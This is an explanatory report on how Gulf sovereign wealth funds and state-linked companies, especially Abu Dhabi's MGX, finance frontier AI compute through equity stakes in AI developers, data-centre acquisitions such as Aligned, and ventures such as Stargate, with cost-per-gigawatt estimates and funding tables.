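# Gulf sovereign wealth and state-linked capital in the financing of frontier AI computing

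## What are Gulf state investors, and how can they finance AI computing?

Gulf state investors are the funds and companies through which the rulers of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait invest public wealth. Since about 2024, several have become large backers of artificial intelligence, buying shares in the companies that develop the leading models and paying for frontier compute, the chips and data centres that train and run those models. Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but holds most of the country's sovereign wealth, so Emirati money in this field nearly always comes from Abu Dhabi.

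Some of these bodies are sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that a state owns and usually finances with oil and gas income or budget surpluses. The funds defined the term in 2008 in a voluntary code called the Santiago Principles. *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, from their association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), summarizes the definition as government ownership, some foreign financial assets, and financial objectives. The definition excludes public pension funds, because their money ultimately belongs to the policy holders, and it also excludes central bank reserves.

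Other investors are state-linked companies, which a government or its fund owns, controls or backs. These are operating businesses that hire engineers, sign leases and buy chips. One is G42, the UAE's leading AI company. The UAE in effect controls it, as Chavez explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), although Microsoft holds a minority stake. Another is Humain, which Saudi Arabia's main fund launched in May 2025.

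### Where the money comes from and who decides

Until the 1990s the four wealthiest Gulf states put most of their oil and gas surpluses into safe bonds, above all US government debt. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, dates the shift from this approach to the oil boom of 2002 to 2008, when export income far exceeded public spending and average government savings rates reached about 40%. Existing funds grew, governments set up new ones, and the money went into companies, infrastructure and property. Kuwait's fund stayed closest to the old model of a broad foreign portfolio, while the Saudi, Qatari and Abu Dhabi funds began taking large stakes in companies and using them to influence how those companies were run.

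Cash from oil is only part of what Gulf state funds hold. Governments also give them shares in state businesses. Global SWF, a firm that tracks state investors, says this is how ADQ grew, which until this year was one of Abu Dhabi's three big funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had about 76% of its assets inside the kingdom in 2023, according to Roll. A fund cannot spend money invested in ports and domestic property on chips unless it sells some of those assets or borrows against them.

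Very few people control the funds' decisions. In Abu Dhabi and Qatar, the funds answer to a supreme council headed by the ruler, who also appoints their governing bodies. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and the council that supervises it. No parliament in the three monarchies oversees the funds. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, is both national security adviser and chair of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA). According to EnterpriseAM, he also chairs MGX, the emirate's specialist AI investor. Qatar's fund has been somewhat less closely tied to political office since 2023, when the central bank governor took it over from the foreign minister.

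People disagree about whether this makes the investments political. Roll thinks the funds mostly aren't direct tools of foreign policy, but that they widen what a ruler can do abroad. Sceptics reply that a fund that gave up returns for influence would, over time, reduce the welfare spending that helps keep these regimes stable. Roll acknowledges that direct evidence of a politically ordered investment is hard to find. But the funds disclose so little about how they make decisions that the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think such investments don't happen.

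### The main bodies

In January 2026 Abu Dhabi's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs resolved to move ADQ's assets into L'imad, a new holding company, as The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* (2026) reported. ADQ held $263 billion, and the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, oversees the enlarged group, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon, the security adviser, used to chair ADQ, so control of its capital passed from him to the crown prince. L'imad has kept the ADQ name for now, and in August it was bidding through that subsidiary for the whole of AD Ports, a port operator, as Khan reported in *AD Ports Group hires HSBC to advise on L'imad takeover bid* (2026).

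The asset figures in the table are Global SWF's for November 2026, as compiled in Universal Asset Owners' *The World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Funds (2026)* (2026). The amounts invested in 2025 are also Global SWF's figures, as reported by EnterpriseAM, and cover all industries.

| Body | Owner | Assets under management, $bn | Invested in 2025, $bn | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | 385 | 32.7 | Technology investor; shareholder in G42 and co-founder of MGX |
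| ADIA | Abu Dhabi | 1,128 (estimate) | 12.9 | Mostly a passive portfolio investor |
| L'imad (absorbed ADQ in January 2026) | Abu Dhabi | 300 | 10.9 (as ADQ) | Infrastructure and industry, with technology among its stated targets |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi; Mubadala and G42 are founding partners | Not among the 20 largest funds listed | – | Specialist investor in AI developers and data centres |
| G42 | UAE-controlled; Microsoft has a minority stake | Operating company | – | Builds and owns data centres, through its subsidiary Khazna |
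| PIF | Saudi Arabia | 906 | 36.2 | Parent of Humain |
| Humain | PIF | Operating company | – | Data centres, cloud services and models |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | 580 (estimate) | 16.6 | Direct investor in foreign companies; parent of Qai |
| Qai | QIA | Operating company | – | Qatar's national AI company, launched in December 2025 |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | 1,002 (estimate) | 6.5 | Mostly a portfolio investor |

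PIF and Mubadala publish their size, but ADIA, KIA and QIA do not, and outside estimates can differ by tens of billions of dollars. One estimate, from Global Finance earlier in the year, put ADIA at $1.18 trillion. Figures differ even for PIF. Global SWF's annual report put it at $1.2 trillion, while PIF's own figure for the end of 2025 is about $906 billion.

The difference between a fund's assets under management and what it invests in a year matters more for AI. Assets under management are the total value of what a fund owns, and nearly all of that money is already invested. ADIA is about three times Mubadala's size but invested well under half as much in 2025. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* gives the 2025 total for state investors worldwide, in a broad category that combines AI and digitalisation. A Bloomberg story reposted by the blog rupertbumfrey (2026)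 attributes $12.9 billion of that total to Mubadala and $6 billion to KIA, which would be nearly everything KIA invested that year.

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures the size of a campus, a group of data centres sharing one site, by its electrical power. A steady load of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, uses about as much electricity as 850,000 average American homes.

*Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), estimates that one gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $41 billion to build. The estimate scales up the cost of a 200 MW campus with roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That campus would require $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for buildings and cooling, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. At one gigawatt, which is five times the size, computing equipment would cost about $28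 billion and everything else $13 billion.

The cost per gigawatt depends on which power is counted. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power that enters the site, and assumes that cooling and other overheads take a sixth of it. Counting only the power that reaches the computing equipment, the same campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses this narrower measure and estimates $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. With the same allowance for overheads, that is roughly $37 billion per gigawatt of site power. The brokerage Bernstein gave a similar estimate in October of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Nvidia's newest chips are at the top of that range and OpenAI's own design is near the bottom.

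These are mostly American costs, but they are roughly the same in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost and sells at similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour in the Gulf barely changes the total.

Mubadala invested $26.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other sovereign fund, according to *26.2 مليار دولار صفقات استحواذ «مبادلة» في التسعة أشهر الأولى من 2026* (2026), a report in the Abu Dhabi newspaper الاتحاد. If all of that money had gone into one AI computing campus, with no borrowing, it would have paid for less than two-thirds of a gigawatt of capacity.

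### Five ways to pay for compute

The big technology companies used to fund their capital spending from their own cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their operations generate. That leaves room for outside money, which Gulf funds and companies can supply in five ways.

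**Buying shares in an AI developer** is the least direct way to finance computing. If the developer issues new shares, the cash goes into its general account, and managers divide it among computing, salaries and other expenses. If the fund buys shares from an employee or an earlier backer, the developer receives nothing. The investor gets a claim on the company's future value and, if the stake is big enough, perhaps a board seat. Share purchases can also carry commercial terms. In a 2024 deal where the money flowed into the Gulf instead, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a board seat and G42's promise to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud.

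**Shares in a data-centre company** make the investor part-owner of a landlord. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the tenant usually owns the computing equipment, while the landlord provides the building and the energy supply. The investor's money therefore mostly pays for the one-third of the cost that isn't chips, and it earns rent from several sites. Buying an existing company from its owners adds no capacity unless the buyer also puts in new capital or the company borrows to expand.

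**A stake in one project.** Developers often place a campus in its own company, funded by a capital stack, meaning layers of equity and debt ranked by who bears losses first. Equity holders take the first loss and keep what remains after lenders are paid. Their money pays for construction and, if the project owns the computing equipment, for chips. They also bear the risk that the power connection comes late or the only tenant leaves. Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus planned with OpenAI, is a Gulf example. G42 funds and owns the site, and Chavez expects American firms to run the AI systems inside it.

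How much computing capacity an equity investment can finance depends heavily on how much is borrowed alongside it. If lenders provide 80% of the funding, $10 billion of equity supports a $50 billion campus, or about 1.2 GW. If they provide only half, the same equity supports a $20 billion campus, or less than 0.5 GW.

**Loans.** A lender gets interest, a repayment date and a claim that ranks ahead of the owners' claims, but normally no vote. Lenders long preferred to finance buildings, which hold their value better than chips, but they have started to finance chips too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt, which lowered the interest rate.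 For the other $4.5 billion, the lenders are relying more directly on Anthropic. A state fund could join such a loan in its own name. It could also put money into a private credit fund that joins the loan, and outsiders might then never learn of the state fund's involvement.

**Purchase or lease of capacity.** A state-linked company can also be the customer, for example by buying chips and running them itself. Humain planned to do this when it agreed with Nvidia in 2025 on a first delivery of 18,000 GB300s for a 500 MW cluster. At 72 chips per rack and Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 142 kW per rack, that delivery would draw about 36 MW, or 7% of the cluster's planned capacity.

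A Gulf state investor may also lease computing equipment, which gives it the use of the machines for some years but nothing to sell at the end. Its lease can still determine whether a campus gets built. Banks lend against a long lease from a customer they trust, known as the anchor tenant, so signing one can bring in billions of dollars that the tenant never puts up itself. The rent is still high. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a US site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year for a company that owns and runs it, and a landlord would want a margin on top. The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful, rising to about $13 billion if it lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

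### Pledged, committed and paid

Headlines about Gulf investment often don't distinguish between pledged, committed and deployed money. A pledge is an unenforceable statement of intent. A commitment binds the investor to provide the money, usually once certain conditions are met. Deployed money has been paid out.

In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. That same year the seven largest Gulf funds, including those of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, together invested a record $119 billion across all countries and industries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Tops List of Sovereign Funds Worldwide in 2025*. That total includes $28.8 billion for PIF's purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts. PIF had committed this money but not yet paid it by the end of the year, because the deal was agreed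 in September 2025 and not due to close until 2026.

The US government can restrict both Gulf investment in American companies and Gulf access to advanced American chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign state's investment in an American business, such as a Gulf fund's stake in a Texas data-centre company, for national security risk. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who abroad may receive advanced American chips, and a Gulf company must meet its requirements to install Nvidia chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre.

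## Where does MGX get its money, and what has it bought?

Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, in 2024. Planning began in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, when Abu Dhabi decided it needed an investor dedicated to AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The founders chose Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who ran Mubadala's direct investments, to lead MGX, and executives from both founders sit on its board, as Semafor reports.

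MGX's two founders, Mubadala and G42, appear to own half each. In July 2025 MGX's management company reported its ownership to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in broad percentage bands. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* includes a transcript of the filing that puts a Mubadala subsidiary and a G42 subsidiary each at between 50% and 75% of the same holding company, which is possible only if each owns exactly 50%. Ithildin is an anonymous site hostile to MGX, so its transcript is weaker evidence than the filing itself.

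Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and ADIA and is also national security adviser and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. A report from late 2025, reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, adds G42 and First Abu Dhabi Bank to the bodies under his influence and puts the group's assets above $1.4 trillion. That total included ADQ, which has since passed to the crown prince.

Sheikh Tahnoon's overlapping roles matter most when MGX invests in companies connected to him. MGX has bought a stake in Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, so he oversees both the investor and the parent of the company it invested in. Anyone else with money in the fund has to trust that MGX paid a fair price.

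### Managing other people's money

Unlike a traditional Gulf sovereign fund, MGX invests money from outside investors as well as from the state. EnterpriseAM describes outside fundraising as rare among Abu Dhabi's state-owned bodies.

MGX's main fund, MGX Fund I LP, is a limited partnership dating from May 2024, according to the register entry *MGX Fund I LP* from Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial free zone. In a limited partnership, each investor promises money up to a fixed limit. The manager picks the investments and calls in the money as needed, usually charging a yearly fee and keeping a share of any profit. The investors can lose whatever they have paid in, and they normally have no vote on individual deals.

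MGX offers them access to shares in the leading AI developers, which were hard to buy until recently because the companies were private and chose their own shareholders. Semafor attributes MGX's success in getting into these deals partly to the standing of Sheikh Tahnoon and of Mubadala's chief, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and partly to a New York office staffed by veterans of venture capital and private equity.

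Outside money lets MGX make larger purchases than Abu Dhabi might want to pay for alone. It also somewhat limits MGX's freedom, because partnerships of this kind normally have to sell their holdings and return the proceeds after a set number of years. MGX would therefore find it harder than Mubadala to keep a poor investment for the sake of a relationship the government valued.

### The $49 billion fund

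On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had closed Fund I to new investors with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) ranks it among the largest investment vehicles focused on AI. By then the fund had bought into 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names six of them: OpenAI, SpaceX, Khazna, the data-centre developer Vantage, TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commitments to Fund I therefore can't all be counted as money for frontier compute, since some of the money has gone into a social network and a crypto business.

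MGX has identified the fund's investors only in general terms, mentioning institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe in a statement quoted by Reddy. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) gives slightly more detail from Bloomberg's sources, who said the money came from regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. MGX has not said how much came from Abu Dhabi bodies and how much from outsiders.

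Even a published split might mislead, because it isn't clear who counts as an outside investor. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager, was in talks in November 2025 to commit up to $1 billion to MGX, according to The Week (2025), though MGX has not named it as an investor. Lunate's backers are ADQ and the investment firm Chimera, and Gulf News has described Lunate's $50 billion fund as part of Sheikh Tahnoon's "empire". Lunate's money would look like third-party money in MGX's accounts, although much of it might have come from bodies close to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX.

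It is harder to estimate how much the Gulf can spend on AI without knowing how much of the $49 billion came from Abu Dhabi's own funds. If most of it did, some of MGX's money is also Mubadala's or ADIA's, and adding the three funds together would count that money twice. If most of it came from foreign pension funds, Abu Dhabi has put in relatively little of its own capital and has mainly provided contacts and chosen the deals.

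It is also unclear how much of the fund MGX has spent. *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) gives MGX's long-term goal as more than $100 billion in assets under management, which would mean investing up to $10 billion a year. At that rate, $49 billion would last about five years. If MGX spent all $49 billion on data centres without borrowing, it would pay for about 1.2 GW of capacity at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt. The true figure could be much lower, because part of the fund buys shares in AI developers, or much higher, because data-centre projects usually involve borrowing.

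### Does Abu Dhabi have $100 billion of AI capital?

In September 2026 ADGM reported that its financial centre accounted for more than $100 billion in "AI-focused capital". Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, noted that the announcement's summary said institutions based in the centre had deployed this money, but the main text said only that they held it, which may mean that some or all of it had not yet been used.

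MGX's fund makes up nearly half of the total. The category also includes an AI-related reinsurance agreement, which covers insurers against their own losses rather than funding the construction of data centres.

Investors have committed $49 billion to MGX, but the money stays in their own accounts, which could be abroad, until MGX calls it in. Neither "held" nor "deployed" therefore describes the full sum well. MGX has certainly deployed some of it. If it had invested $10 billion a year, the top of its intended range, since May 2024, it would have spent about $23 billion by the time of ADGM's announcement, less than half the fund. The $100 billion is a reasonable indication of how much AI investment business is legally based in Abu Dhabi, but a poor guide to how much anyone there has spent on chips and data centres, or could spend next year.

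### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the UAE had more private-market exposure to the AI race by June 2026 than any other Gulf state, because MGX owned shares in three of the leading developers.

Summaries of MGX's board meetings document most of these purchases, including Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* (2024), a 2025 notice from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). The valuation for Anthropic's February round comes from GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that led the round with the investment firm Coatue. The valuation for the May round comes from The National (2026). The amounts in the table are the totals each developer raised from all its investors. A dash marks a missing figure.

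| Developer | Date | Total raised | Valuation | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.6bn | – | Investor |
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | $300bn | Investor |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn | – | Co-lead |
| Anthropic | Before February 2026 | – | – | Bought an earlier stake |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Co-lead |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Investor |
| Anthropic (stock market listing) | November 2026 | $81.3bn | About $1.6tn after the first week | Bought more shares |
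| xAI | January 2026 | $20bn | – | Investor |
| SpaceX (stock market listing) | June 2026 | – | $1.77tn expected just before listing | Shareholder |

The list for OpenAI is incomplete. MGX counts its part in the $122 billion round as its fifth follow-on investment, so it has invested in the company at least six times. The xAI stake changed form soon after the January round, when Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain, another investor in that round, has said its xAI holdings became SpaceX shares.

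The size of a funding round reveals almost nothing about how much MGX put in. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, but it was one of five co-leads listed behind GIC and Coatue, according to Combs (2026) in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. The only public indication of the size of MGX's own investment came two days before the round was announced, when Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that MGX was discussing "hundreds of millions of dollars". That would be at most about 3% of the $30 billion, and the final amount may have differed.

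### The $20 billion gain on Anthropic

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised another $26 billion in a private sale around the same time, according to the Chinese business news report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, its spokesperson told Bloomberg (cited in Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026).

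A gain of that size means MGX owns more than 1% of Anthropic, which was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). It also suggests that MGX bought much of its stake early. Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold between the February round and the listing, so even $1 billion invested in February would have gained little more than $3 billion. Money invested in May would have gained two-thirds at most. To make the rest of its gain from the May round, MGX would have had to supply about $25 billion of the $65 billion raised, which is hard to believe.

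Most of the gain therefore probably comes from shares MGX bought before February, unless its February investment was far larger than Bloomberg's sources expected. Few people seem to have known about the earlier stake. When the February round was announced, EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* treated MGX as a new backer and Qatar's fund as the only known earlier investor from the Middle East.

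An unrealised gain is the amount by which an asset's current value exceeds what its owner paid for it. MGX has to sell shares to turn that gain into cash it can spend on construction, and early shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing. Selling a large block also tends to push the price down. If Fund I owns some of the shares, much of the money from selling those shares would go to the fund's investors, wherever they are, and only part would stay in Abu Dhabi.

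MGX could instead borrow against the shares. But lenders advance only a fraction of the value of a single company's stock, and they ask for repayment or more collateral if its price drops. The gain also brings MGX closer to its goal of $100 billion in assets without new capital, and it would help persuade investors to join a second fund.

If MGX could sell at the closing price and keep the whole $20 billion, it could build about half a gigawatt of computing capacity without borrowing. If the shares fell back to $83, it would lose at least $2.9 billion of the gain. Anthropic gets only what MGX paid it for new shares, and none of the gain.

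### Why back three rivals?

When MGX joined the February round, EnterpriseAM observed that backing one AI developer often looks like taking sides against the others. MGX's investment chief sees less of a conflict. According to Semafor, he thinks OpenAI has the advantage with consumers, Anthropic serves businesses and xAI will win in robotics.

The three companies are not so clearly divided, since all of them sell general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for business customers. A simpler explanation is that MGX invested in all three because nobody knows which will lead in five years. Abu Dhabi may also want good relations with several possible tenants, because it hopes to host these companies' computing as well as own their shares.

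AI developers need so much money that they can't easily turn away investors who also back their competitors. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited by Ya Libnan. OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's two rounds made up $217 billion of that. The developers don't depend on MGX in particular, since the whole of Fund I equals about 12% of what the industry raised in those six months.

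Owning shares in three rivals protects MGX if one of them loses customers to another. It protects MGX much less if customers in general spend less on AI or stock markets lose confidence in the industry, because all three would probably lose value together. The timing of the latest purchases adds to that risk. One strategist, quoted by Dina, described the listing in which MGX bought more Anthropic shares as the largest in history and "late in the A.I. cycle".

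Much of the rest of MGX's portfolio depends on the same demand. As well as Vantage and Khazna, it part-owns Aligned, an American data-centre company, and it is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. A slump in AI could therefore reduce MGX's rental income at the same time as the shares it holds lost value. SpaceX is similarly exposed because it leases out computing capacity. Varghese reports that directors at MGX's October board meeting noted that SpaceX's revenue from this leasing was growing faster.

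In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 GW of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which would get priority access. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the full plan would cost about $123 billion, or two and a half times the size of Fund I. Building all of it would therefore require other investors and lenders who also expect demand for AI to keep growing.

Some of MGX's holdings are less tied to demand for computing. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and uses AI to design drugs, raised $2.1 billion and then $5 billion in 2026, and MGX invested both times. But Abu Dhabi's exposure to the big AI developers goes beyond MGX's shares. G42, which likely owns half of MGX, also owns the site of the Abu Dhabi campus planned with OpenAI. If OpenAI ran short of money, Abu Dhabi could lose both as a shareholder and as a landlord.

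## How does Gulf money reach AI campuses in the United States?

Gulf funds usually buy shares in the US companies that build AI campuses rather than building the campuses themselves. Those companies also borrow much of what they need from insurers, pension funds and other lenders. The Gulf money is usually equity, so it takes losses before the lenders do.

### From bare land to paying tenant

Equity comes first because a new site offers a lender almost nothing to rely on. The developer still has to secure land, permits and a power supply, and may fail to get any one of them. Projects built in 2022 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026).

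Construction debt follows once a site is well advanced. In March 2026 Aligned Data Centers, a Texas developer that MGX and its partners were then buying, arranged a $2.58 billion credit line. The lenders were mainly insurers and pension funds, and six "well-progressed" sites served as collateral, according to Milbank (2026), the lenders' law firm. The loan runs for three years, with two possible one-year extensions, according to CommercialSearch. That is long enough to finish most buildings but too short for the rent to repay the loan.

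Lenders at this stage care a great deal about who the tenant will be. A large technology company typically signs for 10 to 15 years and pays $100 to $150 a month per kilowatt, according to CREFC, a trade association for commercial property finance. At those rates, a 100 MW building would earn $120 million to $180 million a year. Kohli and colleagues estimate that building it would cost $800 million to $1.4 billion, excluding chips. At the midpoints of both ranges, rent would cover the construction cost in a little over seven years, before interest and running expenses. A 15-year lease therefore gives the lender a comfortable margin, but Kohli and colleagues warn that a construction delay can let the tenant cancel.

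Once the tenant is paying rent, the owner can replace the construction loan with longer-term debt. One way is through a securitisation, in which investors buy bonds repaid from the rent. The rating agency KBRA (2026) counted $27 billion of new data-centre securitisations in 2025. Clifford Chance (2026) explains that the size of such a bond depends on the lease, and that the quality of the tenant and its guarantees limits how high the bond's credit rating can be.

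Aligned sold $1.183 billion of these bonds, backed by four campuses, in July 2026, after strong demand let it raise the amount from an initial $905 million. The proceeds will partly repay older debt and partly fund new sites, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). Refinancing can therefore free up money for the next campus without new investment from the owners.

Chips usually need separate finance because they become obsolete long before the building does. Kohli and colleagues put the average life of a chip at about seven years, though some in the industry think it could be as little as three. A landlord can avoid the risk of obsolescence by having the tenant supply the chips. A Gulf fund that owns part of the landlord then pays for none of them.

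### How far does $30 billion of equity go?

If lenders provide a known share of a project's cost, equity has to cover the rest, which gives a simple formula:

assets financed = equity ÷ (1 − debt share)

The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) has published targets that fit this formula. BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), Microsoft and MGX founded AIP in September 2024, and Nvidia and xAI joined later, according to Tom's Hardware. GIP is now part of BlackRock. CRN Australia's *Macquarie sells Aligned Data Centre business for US$40bn* names the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) and Singapore's Temasek among AIP's financial anchor investors.

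AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity and reach as much as $100 billion of investment including debt, according to a July press release from Aligned Data Centers (2026). Debt would make up 70% of the $100 billion. If lenders provided only half the money, the same equity would support $60 billion of investment.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, AIP's target of $100 billion would pay for about 2.4 GW of capacity, including chips. If AIP paid only for buildings, cooling and power, at $13 billion per gigawatt, it could finance 7.7 GW. News reports that convert the target into gigawatts can therefore differ by a factor of three and both be correct, depending on whether they include chips.

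Borrowing lets owners build more capacity with the same equity, but it also increases their losses. If debt funds 70% of a project, a 10% fall in the value of its assets costs the owners a third of their money, and a 30% fall costs them all of it. This is the main reason equity is harder to find than debt. An insurer that needs steady income can lend against a signed lease, while an equity investor has to put money in years earlier and may get nothing back.

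Kohli and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres worldwide will need $1.5 trillion of outside capital through 2028, beyond what the big technology companies can pay from their own cash flow. If 70% of that were debt, equity investors would have to supply the other $450 billion. AIP's $30 billion would be about 7% of that equity.

Sovereign funds suit this layer well because they can invest billions at a time and have no depositors or pensioners who can ask for their money back. MGX's fund is a slightly worse fit than KIA or Mubadala because it will probably have to return its investors' money eventually.

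More equity would not necessarily produce more campuses, though. Kohli and colleagues think the main constraint on development is electricity, not capital. If they are right, much of any extra Gulf money might just raise the price of sites that already have a grid connection.

### The $40 billion purchase of Aligned

AIP's first investment was Aligned Data Centers. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) reported the agreement in October 2025. On 21 July 2026, AIP, MGX and GIP completed the purchase of 100% of the shares from funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors. When Macquarie first invested in 2018, Aligned had two working sites and 85 MW, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). By the time of the sale, it had 51 campuses in the United States, Brazil,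 Mexico and Chile.

The price of about $40 billion for Aligned is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debt as well as its shares. Aligned had substantial debt, so the shares cost less than that, but the buyers' announcement doesn't give separate figures. At AIP's intended debt share of 70%, all the investors together would contribute about $12 billion in equity.

The Gulf's part of that is even harder to estimate, because the consortium announced one price for all of Aligned and no breakdown by investor. At least two Gulf states have money in the company. MGX bought shares in its own name and is also a founder of AIP. KIA is an investor in AIP, and its infrastructure arm, Wren House, had its own lawyers on the deal, according to Milbank (2026), which suggests that Wren House invested too.

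Aligned's stated capacity of more than 6.4 GW includes planned sites as well as working ones. The sale price works out to about $6 billion per gigawatt, less than the $8 billion to $14 billion that Kohli and colleagues estimate for construction excluding chips, so much of the capacity must still be unbuilt. The stated total also rose while the sale was pending, from the 5 GW that Tom's Hardware reported when the buyers agreed the deal.

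One of the unbuilt sites is in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, beside a former coal power station. *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant* (Troy, 2026) described plans for up to three data centres there, each larger than 600,000 square feet. Aligned has since broken ground and gives the planned capacity as 2 GW.

When the purchase closed, the buyers committed another $5 billion of growth capital, but they haven't said how much of it Aligned has received. If the full amount is equity and Aligned borrows at the same 70% ratio, it would support about $17 billion of construction. That would pay for between 1.2 and 2.1 GW of buildings without chips, or roughly one campus the size of Shippingport.

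#### Who rents from Aligned?

Aligned names few of its tenants. One it has named is Lambda, which rents out AI chips and is the customer for a liquid-cooled building near Dallas, according to Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* (2025). Converge Digest reported that Aligned had already signed a "foundational" tenant for a new Ohio campus when it announced the project, but Aligned did not name the tenant in the announcement.

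The four campuses behind the July bonds have 14 customers, and large companies with investment-grade credit pay more than 90% of the rent. Many of those customers are probably cloud providers, but they could be using the buildings for ordinary business software as well as AI. The bonds also cover only four of Aligned's 51 campuses. Counting all of Aligned as frontier compute would overstate how much frontier compute Gulf money has financed.

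### MGX and Stargate

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a company that would invest $500 billion in US data centres for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion. TechInformed reports that OpenAI named all four as the initial equity investors, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

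The best available figure for MGX's contribution comes from a report by The Information, summarised by Data Center Dynamics. According to the report, OpenAI and SoftBank would put in $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX were expected to add $7 billion between them. That makes $45 billion of equity, so the partners would have to borrow $55 billion to reach $100 billion. Reaching the full $500 billion with the same equity would have required 91% debt. The plan therefore depended either on lenders willing to finance an exceptionally large share of it or on much more equity than the partners had reportedly offered.

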